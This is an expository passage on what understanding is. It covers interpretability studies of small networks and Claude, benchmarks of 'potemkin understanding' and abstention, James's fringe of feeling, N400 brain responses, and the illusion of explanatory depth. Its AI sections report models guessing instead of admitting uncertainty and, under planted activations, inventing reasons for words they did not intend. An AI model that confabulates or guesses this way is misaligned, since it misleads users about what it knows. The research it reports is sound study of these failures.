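Nanda and colleagues also tested the two methods separately at different points in training, by disabling either the circuit that uses circles or everything else. The circuit had formed gradually while the network was still relying on memory, and the score on unseen sums rose sharply as the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. So the network changed from something like LOOK-UP into something like EQUATION. Accounts based on internal models and accounts based on abilities both support saying that it came to understand these sums.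 Its understanding is narrow, though, because the circuit is built around 113 and is fixed once training ends. If it had to add on a loop of 100 numbers, it would be in the same position as EQUATION on the Moon.

Larger models are less tidy. Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59 to get 95 by combining three mechanisms. One put the answer at roughly 92, another found that it ended in 95, and a third found that it ended in 5. Beckmann and Queloz describe such models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which good ones work alongside stored answers and crude shortcuts. The crude ones sometimes override the good ones. Researchers have found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but models were still less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and vegetations being institutions than an equally valid one about apples being fruits.

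Like models, people use shortcuts and find it harder to accept valid arguments with silly premises. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain a great deal. A correct answer from a model doesn't reveal which of its mechanisms produced it, so it gives less reason to trust the next answer than the same answer from a person would.

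### Models that define a concept and misapply it

A model can also resemble the student who recites the investigator's explanation. In one example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues explain why such a pattern matters by asking why exams work for people. Let an interpretation of a concept be a function f that marks each relevant text, such as a proposed definition or example, as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let f* be the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions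 can therefore rule out every human misunderstanding. They call the smallest such set of questions a keystone. If a person's f agrees with f* on the keystone, then f = f*. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of the story, if its f agrees with f* on the keystone but f ≠ f*.

To see how common this was, they used a correct definition as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify something as an example of the concept or not, produce an example, or edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. The table gives the failure rates for concepts that a model had defined correctly.

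| Task | All models | Best model | Worst model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

The classification figures look worse than they are because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate, so that a score of 1 matches guessing, which gets half of those questions right. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models got a little over a quarter of the answers wrong. The other two rates are plain proportions, and failing 40% of the time is poor for a system that has just given the right definition.

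On Hills's account, these models had one or two of the abilities that understanding requires and were weak in the rest. It is less clear that they failed in a way no person would. Kitcher's science students can also state a law and then misapply it, so a correct definition isn't a perfect keystone for people either. Some of the tasks also look hard. For psychological biases, the models had to judge posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a person who could define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with an expert about some of the posts. The rhyming example is more convincing, because hardly anyone who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme and hear that two words don't rhyme would offer them as a rhyme.

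The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so these rates shouldn't be taken as a measure of current systems. The method is still useful because it checks whether a model that defines a concept correctly also applies it correctly, instead of just counting correct definitions.

### New proofs

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that the intelligence in a model's answers belongs to the people who wrote the text it learned from. They report that when many texts give the same answer to a question, models may repeat that answer even after a small change to the question has made it nonsense. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall puzzle, which asks whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. Models were solving the altered version a year or so later, which Collins and Thorne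 attribute to what people had written about it in the meantime, or to corrections by hand, rather than to better reasoning.

That may be true of a famous puzzle, but it is hard to extend to mathematics. AI systems now prove theorems that nobody had proved before, and they can write proofs in a formal language that lets a separate program check every step. The systems learned their methods from human writing, as mathematicians do, but they can't have found the proof of a new theorem there. One of the abilities Hills requires is drawing correct conclusions in unfamiliar cases, and a new proof is therefore much better evidence of that ability than an exam score. Turning a known proof into a form that a program can check is evidence of another ability on her list, following another person's explanation, especially if the original proof leaves gaps.

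Grimm and Woodward would want to know more. Take a very simple theorem, that the sum of two odd numbers is even. Its proof is one line:

(2m + 1) + (2n + 1) = 2(m + n + 1).

Someone who understands why two odd numbers have an even sum sees that the ones left over from each number make a pair, and can say at once that three odd numbers would have an odd sum. A program could check the proof without being able to say anything about three numbers. A formal proof records exactly which assumptions each step uses, but a system that produces one may still be unable to say which assumptions the theorem doesn't need, or what would be true instead if one of them changed. We can ask the system these questions, and good answers would be strong evidence that it had grasped how the theorem depends on its assumptions.

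For Kvanvig and Kelp, a formal proof has almost everything one could ask of a body of information, since every statement in it rests on earlier ones in the right way. But these connections are in the proof, and hardly anyone would say that the program that checks them all understands the theorem. Whether the system that wrote the proof is any different depends on how it found the steps. It may have found them by identifying what the theorem depends on, or by trying a huge number of possibilities until the checker accepted one. Nanda and colleagues could answer that question for a small network that adds, but the proof alone isn't enough to answer it for a large system.

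Elgin's view suggests a further reason not to equate a correct proof with understanding. Mathematicians often rely on pictures that are strictly false, such as a curve made of tiny straight lines. A formal proof cannot include such pictures, so it can be entirely correct without helping a reader see why the theorem is true.

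## What produces the feeling that words make sense

A reader can understand every line of a proof and still not see why one of them follows from those before it. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea takes this example from the philosopher Michael Dummett and argues that following reasoning usually involves a feeling that each step is good. People can have the same feeling about an invalid step. James thought that a similar feeling accompanies almost every sentence people hear or read, and accounts for much of their impression that the sentence means something.

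### James's fringe

According to James, thinking includes feelings of how words and images are related, as well as the definite words and images themselves. He says we ought to speak of a feeling of "if" or "but" as readily as of a feeling of blue. Someone trying to recall a forgotten name, for example, has nothing definite in mind but rejects wrong names at once, and the gap for one name feels different from the gap for another. James calls this dim awareness of relations the fringe of a thought. He compares it to the overtones of a musical note, which nobody hears separately but which make the same note sound different on different instruments.

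James thinks each word in a sentence has three fringes. The listener feels that the word belongs to the same language and vocabulary as the others, fits the expected grammar, and leads closer to a conclusion. If all three are present and the conclusion seems worth reaching, he thinks anyone will accept the sentence as rational thought.

James supports this by describing what happens when one of the fringes is missing. He scrambles a sentence about how the English banished Napoleon to Saint Helena, so that it begins "Elba the Napoleon English faith had banished broken to he". All the words suit the subject, but the result sounds like nonsense. A word from the wrong vocabulary, such as "rat-trap" in a philosophical lecture, startles even a drowsy listener. He adds that listeners mentally correct "casualty" to "causality" while paying too little attention to know what the sentence means.

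People can easily miss that a sentence makes no sense when its vocabulary and grammar are right. James recalls a newspaper report in which birdsong filled the tree-tops, "making the air moist, cool, and pleasant", and supposes that many readers missed the problem, as the reporter had. He also quotes a 784-page book that he considers nonsense throughout, about fluids that flow with "their respective atmospheric fruitage up to the altitudinal limit of their expansibility", though it may have seemed perfectly rational to its author. He concludes that any string of words can make sense subjectively, even the wildest words in a dream, as long as the person doesn't doubt that they belong together.

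James also gives the example of someone reading aloud from a book too difficult for them. They may understand hardly any of its ideas, but they still stress the right words, because "no more" leads them to expect "than" and a noun leads them to expect a verb. James takes this as evidence that readers feel the form of a sentence before they reach its end. He knew that other psychologists would say the expectation was just a brain process and that the reader feels only its results. The example fits both views, since an expectation could guide the voice whether or not the reader felt it.

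The fringe also connects two of James's three candidates for understanding. He says that acquaintance and knowledge-about differ almost entirely in whether a thought has a fringe. If so, felt coherence is how a person experiences their knowledge of relations, and it is hardly a separate candidate. But the Boston book shows that people may feel the wrong relations. Its words belong together because they come from the same sort of text, a kind of link that Campbell had explained, but nobody could say how the things the words stand for are related.

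James also suggests that when the words share a vocabulary and the grammar is familiar, the feeling of rationality may be "the mere absence of shock" rather than a feeling in its own right. On this view, people reading a newspaper mostly feel nothing about whether it makes sense until they reach something that doesn't.

### A feeling of rightness

Mangan (2008), in *Representation, Rightness and The Fringe*, treats the feeling as positive and calls it rightness. He holds that it signals how well the parts of what a person is perceiving or thinking about fit together, and that its opposite, wrongness, signals that they don't fit.

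Mangan demonstrates both with a paragraph much like Bransford and Johnson's passage about laundry. It says that a seashore is better than a street, that birds seldom get too close and that a rock will serve as an anchor. Most readers find this unpleasantly disjointed. Then Mangan supplies the word "kite", and the sentences suddenly belong together, although the words on the page look the same as before. His second demonstration is to repeat a word aloud ten or twenty times. The sound stays much the same, but the felt meaning fades away.

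The kite paragraph is good evidence that rightness can be a distinct and quite strong feeling. It is weaker evidence about ordinary reading, because readers struggle with the paragraph until they learn its topic, and relief after a struggle is easy to notice. Someone who knew from the first line that the paragraph was about kites might have felt only the absence of shock that James describes.

Mangan argues that people need such a feeling because they can be conscious of very little at once. Someone looking at *Las Meninas*, Velázquez's painting of the Spanish court, attends to a face, then a ribbon, then the mirror on the back wall, but feels throughout that the whole picture fits together. According to Mangan, the viewer connects the parts almost entirely non-consciously, and the feeling of rightness is a brief summary of the result. The same would be true of a long paragraph, since a reader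 who reaches the last sentence no longer has the first one in mind.

May (2004), in *An information processing view of fringe consciousness*, objects that if rightness measures how well processing is going, some further process has to observe it. That process begins to look like a small person in the head, whose own understanding would need explaining. Shea's account suggests an answer. He describes signals that track how reliable or smooth a mental process is and then change what happens next. For example, a signal of uncertainty makes a person more likely to stop and look for more information. It can do this without anyone inspecting it and without the person having a concept of certainty, which is why researchers can find such signals in infants and animals.

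In *The sensation of making sense*, Woody and Szechtman also argue that these fringe feelings are essentially motivational and began as solutions to problems of survival. They reject Mangan's description of the feelings as non-sensory because it makes consciousness seem separable from sensation. On their view, the discomfort of reading the kite paragraph is more like an urge to check the front door than a report about the text.

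### Three words and a hidden link

Psychologists have studied the feeling of coherence with much simpler materials than sentences. In 1990 Kenneth Bowers and colleagues introduced a task in which people see three words and judge whether a fourth word links them. Zander, Öllinger and Volz (2016), in *Intuition and Insight*, give the example of "salt", "deep" and "foam", which all suggest "sea", while "dream", "ball" and "book" have no such link. People do better than chance even when they can't name the fourth word. In another of Bowers's tasks, people saw up to 15 clues to a single word and came gradually closer to the answer as the clues accumulated. Bowers concluded that the clues activate related words in memory, and that this activation guides people before it is strong enough for the answer to come to mind.

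In both experiments in *On the speed of intuition*, Bolte and Goschke (2005) found that people distinguished linked from unlinked sets of words better than chance when they had not found the linking word. Participants had to respond when a signal appeared, which in some trials was only 1.5 seconds after the words. Finding the linking word usually takes more than two seconds, so participants had little time to find it and then forget it, or to partly find it by deliberate searching.

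In *A fluency-affect intuition model*, Topolinski (2009) reviews experiments he and Fritz Strack ran to find out where these judgements come from. They proposed that the three words jointly activate the linking word, which makes the last of the three easier to read. The unexpected ease produces a slight pleasure, which people take as a sign that the words belong together.

The first step has good support. People who had just read "milk", "cloud" and "rabbit" were quicker than usual to recognise "white" as a real word, even though nobody had told them the three words had anything in common. They were slower than usual when the three words pointed to a different linking word. But the effect vanished in people who were trying to find the linking word, perhaps because they were testing one clue at a time.

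To measure ease of reading, the researchers asked people to decide whether all three words were real. People took 57 milliseconds less for linked sets than for unlinked sets matched in length, how common the words were and similar respects. To measure pleasure, the researchers recorded the activity of facial muscles. Compared with unlinked words, linked words slightly activated the muscle used in smiling and relaxed the one used in frowning. They also relaxed a forehead muscle that may express surprise. So linked words seem to bring a little pleasure and a little less surprise, and James may have been partly right about the absence of shock. The two effects are hard to separate here because the comparison is with words that don't fit together.

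In the most revealing experiment, Topolinski and Strack played background music and told some participants that it was affecting their emotional reactions to the words. These people could no longer tell linked sets from unlinked ones, presumably because they attributed their pleasure to the music and disregarded it as a clue. Participants told that the music was affecting how easily they could read did as well as those given no such explanation. In a related experiment, people read linked sets about 60 milliseconds faster and liked them more, but didn't rate them as easier to read. People seem to feel the pleasure but not the ease of reading that causes it.

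Topolinski and Strack also produced the feeling artificially. People more often judged that words belonged together if the print stood out clearly from the background, if they had seen the words before, or if a smiling face had flashed up too briefly for them to notice. This happened whether or not the words were linked. People even judged unlinked sets that were pleasant and clearly printed to be coherent more often than linked sets that were unpleasant and faint. So the feeling doesn't depend only on meaning. *Semantic versus perceptual priming* found, by contrast, that showing people words related in meaning beforehand made their judgements more accurate as well as more confident.

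A similar result holds for something closer to grammar. People who have studied letter strings generated by complicated rules can often tell whether a new string follows them, even though they can't state the rules. Clear print and a hidden smiling face also made people more likely to accept these strings. The strings mean nothing, so familiar patterns alone can produce a feeling of fitting together, as James's second fringe requires.

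*The language of intuition* (2020) proposes that people are instead detecting thematic relations among the three words. These relations hold between things that go together in a situation, such as a chicken and a farmyard, rather than things of the same kind, such as a chicken and a sparrow. In three sets of published data, thematic relations between pairs of the words predicted more than half of the variation in how coherent people found them. When the researchers varied the thematic relations and the common link independently, the thematic relations drove the judgements. These findings seriously challenge the idea that people sense a hidden fourth word, but they are less of a challenge to Topolinski's account of ease and pleasure, since words from the same situation could also be easier to read together.

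People in these experiments don't have to understand anything that someone has said. Three words in a row have no grammar and lead to no conclusion, so the experiments test at most the first of James's three fringes, and he thought a sentence needed all of them.

### The brain's response to words that don't fit

Brain recordings show something like James's shock when a word doesn't fit its sentence. In *Reading Senseless Sentences* (1980), Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard showed people seven-word sentences one word at a time while recording the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Most of the sentences ended sensibly, but some did not, such as "He spread the warm bread with socks." About 400 milliseconds after the out-of-place word appeared, the recording showed a negative wave, now known as the N400, which was larger for strongly inappropriate endings than for mildly odd ones. A sensible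 last word in unusually large type produced a different, positive wave, so the N400 was not a response to surprise in general.

Later studies found that grammatical errors typically produce another response, a positive wave at about 600 milliseconds. The brain therefore seems to distinguish, at least roughly, between the kinds of misfit James described, a word whose meaning doesn't fit its context and a word in the wrong grammatical form.

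The N400 depends on the whole context as well as the sentence. In *When Peanuts Fall in Love* (2006), Mante Nieuwland and Jos van Berkum had people listen to a story about a peanut that sang and danced because it had met a girl. By the end, "the peanut was salted" produced a larger N400 than "the peanut was in love". This resembles the effect of the word "kite", since what came earlier determined which words fit.

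But a word can fit in this sense and still make the sentence false. Ira Fischler and colleagues (1983) found that "bird" produces a small N400 in "A robin is not a bird", which is false, while "tree" produces a large one in "A robin is not a tree", which is true. The response followed the association between the words, much as in the experiments with three words, and "not" made little difference, even though the participants knew which sentences were true.

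The connection with language models is word probability. A model gives every possible next word a probability, p, and the word's surprisal is −log₂ p bits. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. The table uses invented probabilities for the word after "He spread the warm bread with".

| Next word | Probability | Surprisal |
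| --- | --- | --- |
| butter | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| jam | 1 in 8 | 3 bits |
| anchovies | 1 in 4,096 | 12 bits |
| socks | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 bits |

Stefan Frank and colleagues (2015) recorded the brain activity of 24 people reading 205 ordinary English sentences, and calculated the surprisal of each word with several simple language models. Words with higher surprisal produced a larger N400. Researchers had usually measured how predictable a word is by asking people to complete the sentence and counting how many chose that word. In *So Cloze yet so Far*, James Michaelov, Seana Coulson and Benjamin Bergen (2022) found that probabilities from models such as GPT-3 predicted the size of the N400 better than these counts did.

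So a system that has learned only to predict text computes a quantity that closely tracks the brain's response to words that don't fit. The brain may not compute the same thing, and improbable words can still make sense, as anchovies on warm bread do. The newspaper sentence about birdsong doesn't make sense, but "moist", "cool" and "pleasant" are all ordinary things to say about the air, so probably none of them would have a very high surprisal. Word probability seems to match James's fringes of vocabulary and grammar better than his third, the sense that the sentence is getting somewhere.

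The N400, like the 60 milliseconds of easier reading that Topolinski's participants didn't notice, can signal whether a word fits without any corresponding feeling. Steven Luck, Edward Vogel and Kimron Shapiro (1996) showed people a rapid stream of items and asked them to report a number and then judge whether a word was related to one they had seen earlier. When the word came soon after the number, people often missed it and judged badly. Unrelated words still produced as large an N400 as when people saw them clearly.

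### Signals of fit in language models

If people can have the signal without the feeling, finding a similar signal in a language model is not by itself evidence that the model feels anything. Shea's description still provides a useful test of whether models have such signals. The signal should track how well some process is going and change what the system does next. Giving "socks" a low probability meets only the first condition.

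A better candidate comes from research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes what happened inside the model when it was asked which sport a named person plays. By default, the model activated features that led it to say it couldn't answer. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activated known-name features that suppressed the refusal, and the model answered "basketball". The model declined to answer for Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up. When they artificially activated the known-name features, it said that Batkin played chess.

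The signal can also misfire without interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he had not written. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model had too little information about his papers to answer correctly. A person can similarly find a face familiar without knowing whose it is. Javier Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models for films, cities, songs and athletes. By changing these features, they could make a model refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

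These features meet both parts of Shea's test, since they track whether a name is familiar and affect whether the model answers. They are more like James's sense of familiarity than his sense that a whole sentence is coherent. The two are related in people. Topolinski found that participants were more likely to think they had seen one of three words before when the three words shared a link.

Another experiment tests something closer to the feeling that a word fits what one meant to say. James had argued that speakers accept or reject words according to whether they fit what they intended to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into a model's own answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the internal activity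 for "bread" at an earlier point, as if the model had already been thinking of it, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. This suggests that the model was comparing the word with a record of its earlier states, not just noticing that the word looked odd. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but it wasn't reliable even in those models.

Models can also estimate how likely their answers are to be right. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. The estimates were fairly accurate for large models and questions in a suitable format, so about 70% of answers rated 70% likely were correct. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence was well matched to its accuracy after pretraining, but less so after posttraining.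 A model may therefore have a reasonable internal signal of doubt that no longer shows in its answers.

Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame this partly on how people score models. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing earns 0.3 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so "I don't know" scores higher. Most widely used tests had no such penalty, so developers who trained models to do well on them were also training the models to guess when they were unsure.

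The nearest equivalent of James's nonsense book is a question that has no sensible answer. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Models should decline to answer many of these questions, for instance because they rest on a false assumption or leave out essential information. Even the best models of the time often answered anyway, and larger models did little better. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning, which improves performance on mathematics, made models on average 24% worse at declining. Such training mostly rewards reaching an answer, which may teach a model to treat every question as if it had one.

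A model that doesn't object to a false assumption may still have an internal signal that something is wrong. It may answer anyway because people usually want an answer. To find out, researchers would have to look for that signal, as they did with familiar names, and test whether strengthening it makes the model object.

A fluent reply also does not mean that a model has found the sense in what it read. When a model turned Lupyan and Yang's old mare into a woman pacing a room, every word of its answer fitted the others, so checking whether the words belonged together would not have revealed the mistake.

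## How well the feeling of understanding tracks understanding

The feeling of understanding could be good evidence of understanding whether or not it is part of what understanding is, just as a driver can rely on a fuel gauge even though the needle isn't fuel. Its value as evidence depends a lot on how it goes wrong. A gauge that always reads a little high still shows which of two tanks is fuller, but a gauge that moves regardless of the fuel is useless. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* draws a similar distinction for reading between absolute accuracy, which concerns whether people think they have understood more than they have, and relative accuracy, which concerns whether they can tell what they understood well from what they understood badly.

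### Explaining how a zip works

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items worked, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski 2009) reports that they re-rated their knowledge after each step, and that the ratings fell strongly. Many people were shocked at how little they knew. The first two groups were small, 16 graduate students and 33 undergraduates at Yale, but later studies found the same effect in children and in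 experts.

Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and it mostly concerns how things work. People's ratings hardly fell when the researchers asked about national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta, so the effect isn't just general overconfidence. One likely reason is that people find out at once whether they know the capital of Peru, but seldom have to explain a zip and wouldn't know when the explanation was complete. They may also count what they can see on the device as something they know. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that "How does this work?" often means "How do I use it?", so some people may have been rating how well they could use a can opener.

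A lower second rating doesn't prove that the first was too high, since people who have just struggled to write an explanation may rate themselves too low. Rebecca Lawson's study of bicycles (2006) helps here because it tested what people knew. Many drew the chain around both wheels, which would stop the front wheel from steering. Even some experienced cyclists made mistakes.

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested whether people lower their ratings of their own understanding only for the thing they have tried to explain. They recruited 240, 327 and 264 people online for three experiments. Participants rated how well they understood six items, explained one and then rated all six again. In the last two experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item. The table gives the average ratings before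 and after.

| Experiment | Item explained | Other items | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.99 → 3.60 | 3.99 → 3.45 | none |
| 2 | 3.47 → 3.11 | 3.47 → 3.03 | 3.56 → 3.37 |
| 3 | 4.07 → 3.86 | 4.01 → 3.59 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

The drops for the explained item were small, between 0.11 and 0.20 standard deviations. In the second experiment, copying out the description lowered ratings about half as much as explaining did, so part of the usual drop seems to come from rating oneself twice. Explaining one item also lowered people's ratings for the others, even in the third experiment, where the items included snow, earthquakes and trade with China as well as zips.

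That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people lower their rating for zips because they have found gaps in their knowledge of zips, since explaining a speedometer can't reveal those gaps. It may instead remind people what a real explanation involves, so that they apply a stricter standard to every item. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, objects that Meyers and colleagues collected all the second ratings on one page, which invites people to compare the items. But Wilson's own participants, who explained six devices out of twelve, also lowered their ratings for the other six, by even more than for the ones they had explained. In a second experiment, part of the drop remained a week later.

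Wilson also considers regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the average when people rate the same items again. This can't easily explain why a whole group's average falls, because low ratings should rise while high ones fall. It would matter if researchers re-tested only the items that people had rated highly.

People's ratings of their own understanding also depend on what they are told *other* people know. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described invented natural phenomena to volunteers and told some of them that scientists understood the phenomena. Brown University (2016) reports that in the last of their experiments, with 257 volunteers, those who were told this rated their own understanding at 2.10 on average, compared with 1.90 for the others. The difference is small, but it can't reflect anything the volunteers had learned about the phenomena, because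 nobody had explained them. The researchers had even reminded the volunteers that a description is not an explanation. Similarly, a person who defers to experts about "arthritis" can use the word properly without knowing much medicine, but may also feel that they know more than they do.

### Telling which text one has understood

Psychologists usually measure relative accuracy by giving people several texts, asking how well they understood each one and then testing them. Suppose a reader thinks they understood text A best, then B, C and D, and scores 7, 5, 9 and 4 on the tests. The four texts make six pairs. The reader has put four of the pairs in the right order and two in the wrong order, because they did better on C than on A or B. A common measure, gamma, subtracts the wrong pairs from the right ones and divides by the total:

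(4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33.

A score of 1 would mean that every pair was in the right order, and 0 that the reader did no better than guessing.

*How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?* (Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, 2020) combined results for 145 groups of people from 94 studies. The average correlation between judged and tested comprehension was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.26). If we read this figure as a gamma correlation, people ranked about 62% of pairs of texts in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The feeling of understanding is therefore a weak guide to which text a person has understood better.

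The correlation is low partly because a few questions measure comprehension only roughly, and rough measurement weakens any correlation. If the tests had a reliability of 0.5 and the judgements 0.8, for example, the standard correction would raise the correlation from 0.24 to 0.24 / √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.38, which is still too low to rely on.

People seem to notice quite reliably when they are lost, but much less reliably when they have followed each sentence and missed how the argument fits together. We would expect this if, as James suggested, the feeling of understanding is often just an absence of shock. It would also explain why the correlation is so low even though Bransford and Johnson's listeners rated the laundry passage very differently depending on whether they knew its topic. That passage hardly made sense without its title, whereas most texts in comprehension studies make sense to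 everyone who takes part, and the readers differ in whether they have worked out what follows from them.

Readers judge their understanding more accurately when they go by their grasp of the gist rather than their memory for details. In 2003 Keith Thiede and Mary Anderson had people write summaries of texts they had read. Those who wrote them after a delay were much better at telling which texts they had understood than those who wrote them straight away. Just after reading, people can repeat details from the page, but later they mostly have the gist, so writing a summary shows them whether they can reconstruct it.

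Explaining something doesn't always correct overconfidence about it. *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?* compared four groups of 34 students. One group recalled what they had studied, and the other three explained it in writing, in a chat or aloud. All four groups still overestimated their understanding afterwards, by 0.50 to 0.85 standard deviations. Being good at learning doesn't seem to help either. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, a meta-analysis covering 2,406 people, found that better learners were slightly worse at predicting which items they would remember, partly because they remembered things they had expected to forget. This result is about memory and may not apply to understanding a text.

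### Sentences that sound profound

All these studies used material that had a meaning to understand. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, instead used grammatical sentences made of randomly combined buzzwords, with no intended meaning. *Culture as a Moderator of Epistemically Suspect Beliefs* gives the example "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", which came from a website that generates such sentences. In the 2015 paper's first study, 280 Canadian students rated ten of these sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average was about 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and about a quarter of the students gave an average of 3 or more.

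Later samples have given similar averages. *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound* reports 2.66 for the same ten sentences of random words, only half a point below the 3.16 for a set of meaningful ones. The meaningful set is called "mundane" but includes "A wet person does not fear the rain", which other researchers count as a motivational quotation.

Part of the explanation is that some people rate everything highly. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.52, so people who found the random sentences profound tended to find the sayings profound too. The difference between a person's ratings for the two is a better measure of whether they can tell sense from nonsense. *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior* used this difference with Swedish sentences and found a weaker correlation, 0.21. Its participants judged how "meaningful and worth considering" each sentence was, which is closer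 to asking whether it made sense. On that 6-point scale, "The hidden meaning transforms the abstract beauty" averaged 2.62, below the midpoint, so most readers had at least some doubts.

Wood, Jawadi and Hengerer (2024), in *Abstract Thought Leads to Unparalleled Beauty*, tested 213 adults aged 24 to 78 and found that those who knew more words were less impressed by the nonsense, which helped to explain why older adults did better. This suggests that readers with a limited vocabulary may blame their own ignorance when a sentence seems strange and assume that the writer meant something.

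That assumption is often reasonable. A physics student who reads that a particle has no definite position should probably not dismiss it as nonsense. Readers of the random sentences could also supply their own meaning, such as that things seem more beautiful once we know what they symbolise. But then the thought is the reader's, and finding the sentence profound is poor evidence that they have understood it.

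### When insight is right

The best evidence that the feeling is reliable comes from puzzles. Carola Salvi and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, gave people sets of three words like Bowers's, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and asked for the linking word, here "apple". After each answer, people said whether it had come suddenly or they had worked it out step by step. Sudden answers were right 93.7% of the time and worked-out answers 78.3%. The same pattern appeared with anagrams, picture puzzles and blurred images. The time limit probably explains some of the difference, because people working through the possibilities can guess just before time runs out, while people waiting for an insight have nothing to offer.

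Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested whether a feeling of insight about one thing could make an unrelated claim seem true. They showed 300 people statements in which one word was an anagram, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Solving the anagram gives the word "lithium" but no evidence about which metal is lightest. Even so, people who solved the anagram rated the statement as truer, even when it was false. The effect was strongest, at 0.63 standard deviations, when they reported a moment of insight.

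The effect has held up in larger samples. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (2022), Laukkonen and colleagues used statements that are hard to check, such as the claim that people's core qualities are fixed. In their first experiment and its direct replication, with 3,000 participants in total, people found the claims truer after solving an anagram with a moment of insight. A second experiment, with 1,564 people, showed that the insight had to come at the same time as the claim.

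The puzzle answers are easier to check than the worldviews. Someone who thinks of "apple" can try it with each of the three words in a second or two, and a wrong answer soon stops feeling right. People can't check a claim about human nature, or an explanation of how inflation works, that quickly. So the accuracy of insight in puzzles gives little reason to trust the same feeling about a theory.

### Trout's argument

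Philosophers of science care whether the feeling of understanding is accurate because they often judge explanations by the understanding those explanations would give. *Explanatory Quality and Felt Understanding* (McCain, 2022) cites Peter Lipton's view that the best explanation is the one that would, if true, provide the deepest understanding. If people misjudge how well they understand things, they may choose the wrong explanation.

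In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout argues that the sense of understanding is not sufficient for a good explanation, because scientists have had it about many false theories. *What's a SOU worth?* (University of Pittsburgh, 2010), John Norton's account of a later talk by Trout, gives examples. Aristotle thought that the direction of the wind affected the sex of offspring, and Descartes thought that a birthmark formed when a pregnant woman looked at the sun. The feeling is not necessary either, since many physicists use quantum mechanics with great success while complaining that it makes no sense to them.

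However, something can be good evidence without being necessary or sufficient. Smoke, for example, is good evidence of fire, even though each can occur without the other. Trout therefore also needs to claim that the feeling is *unreliable*, and traces it partly to two biases.

Hindsight can make an explanation seem convincing, because once we know the outcome, it looks as though it had to happen. After President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to recall the probabilities they had given beforehand to various outcomes. People tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the outcomes that occurred.

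The other is overconfidence. Trout cites a study by Stuart Oskamp (1965), who gave 32 people, including clinical psychologists, a patient's life story in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. The story must have made more and more sense to them as it became richer, and their confidence rose from 33% to 53%. But the proportion of answers they predicted correctly only rose from 26% to 28%, when guessing would have given 20%.

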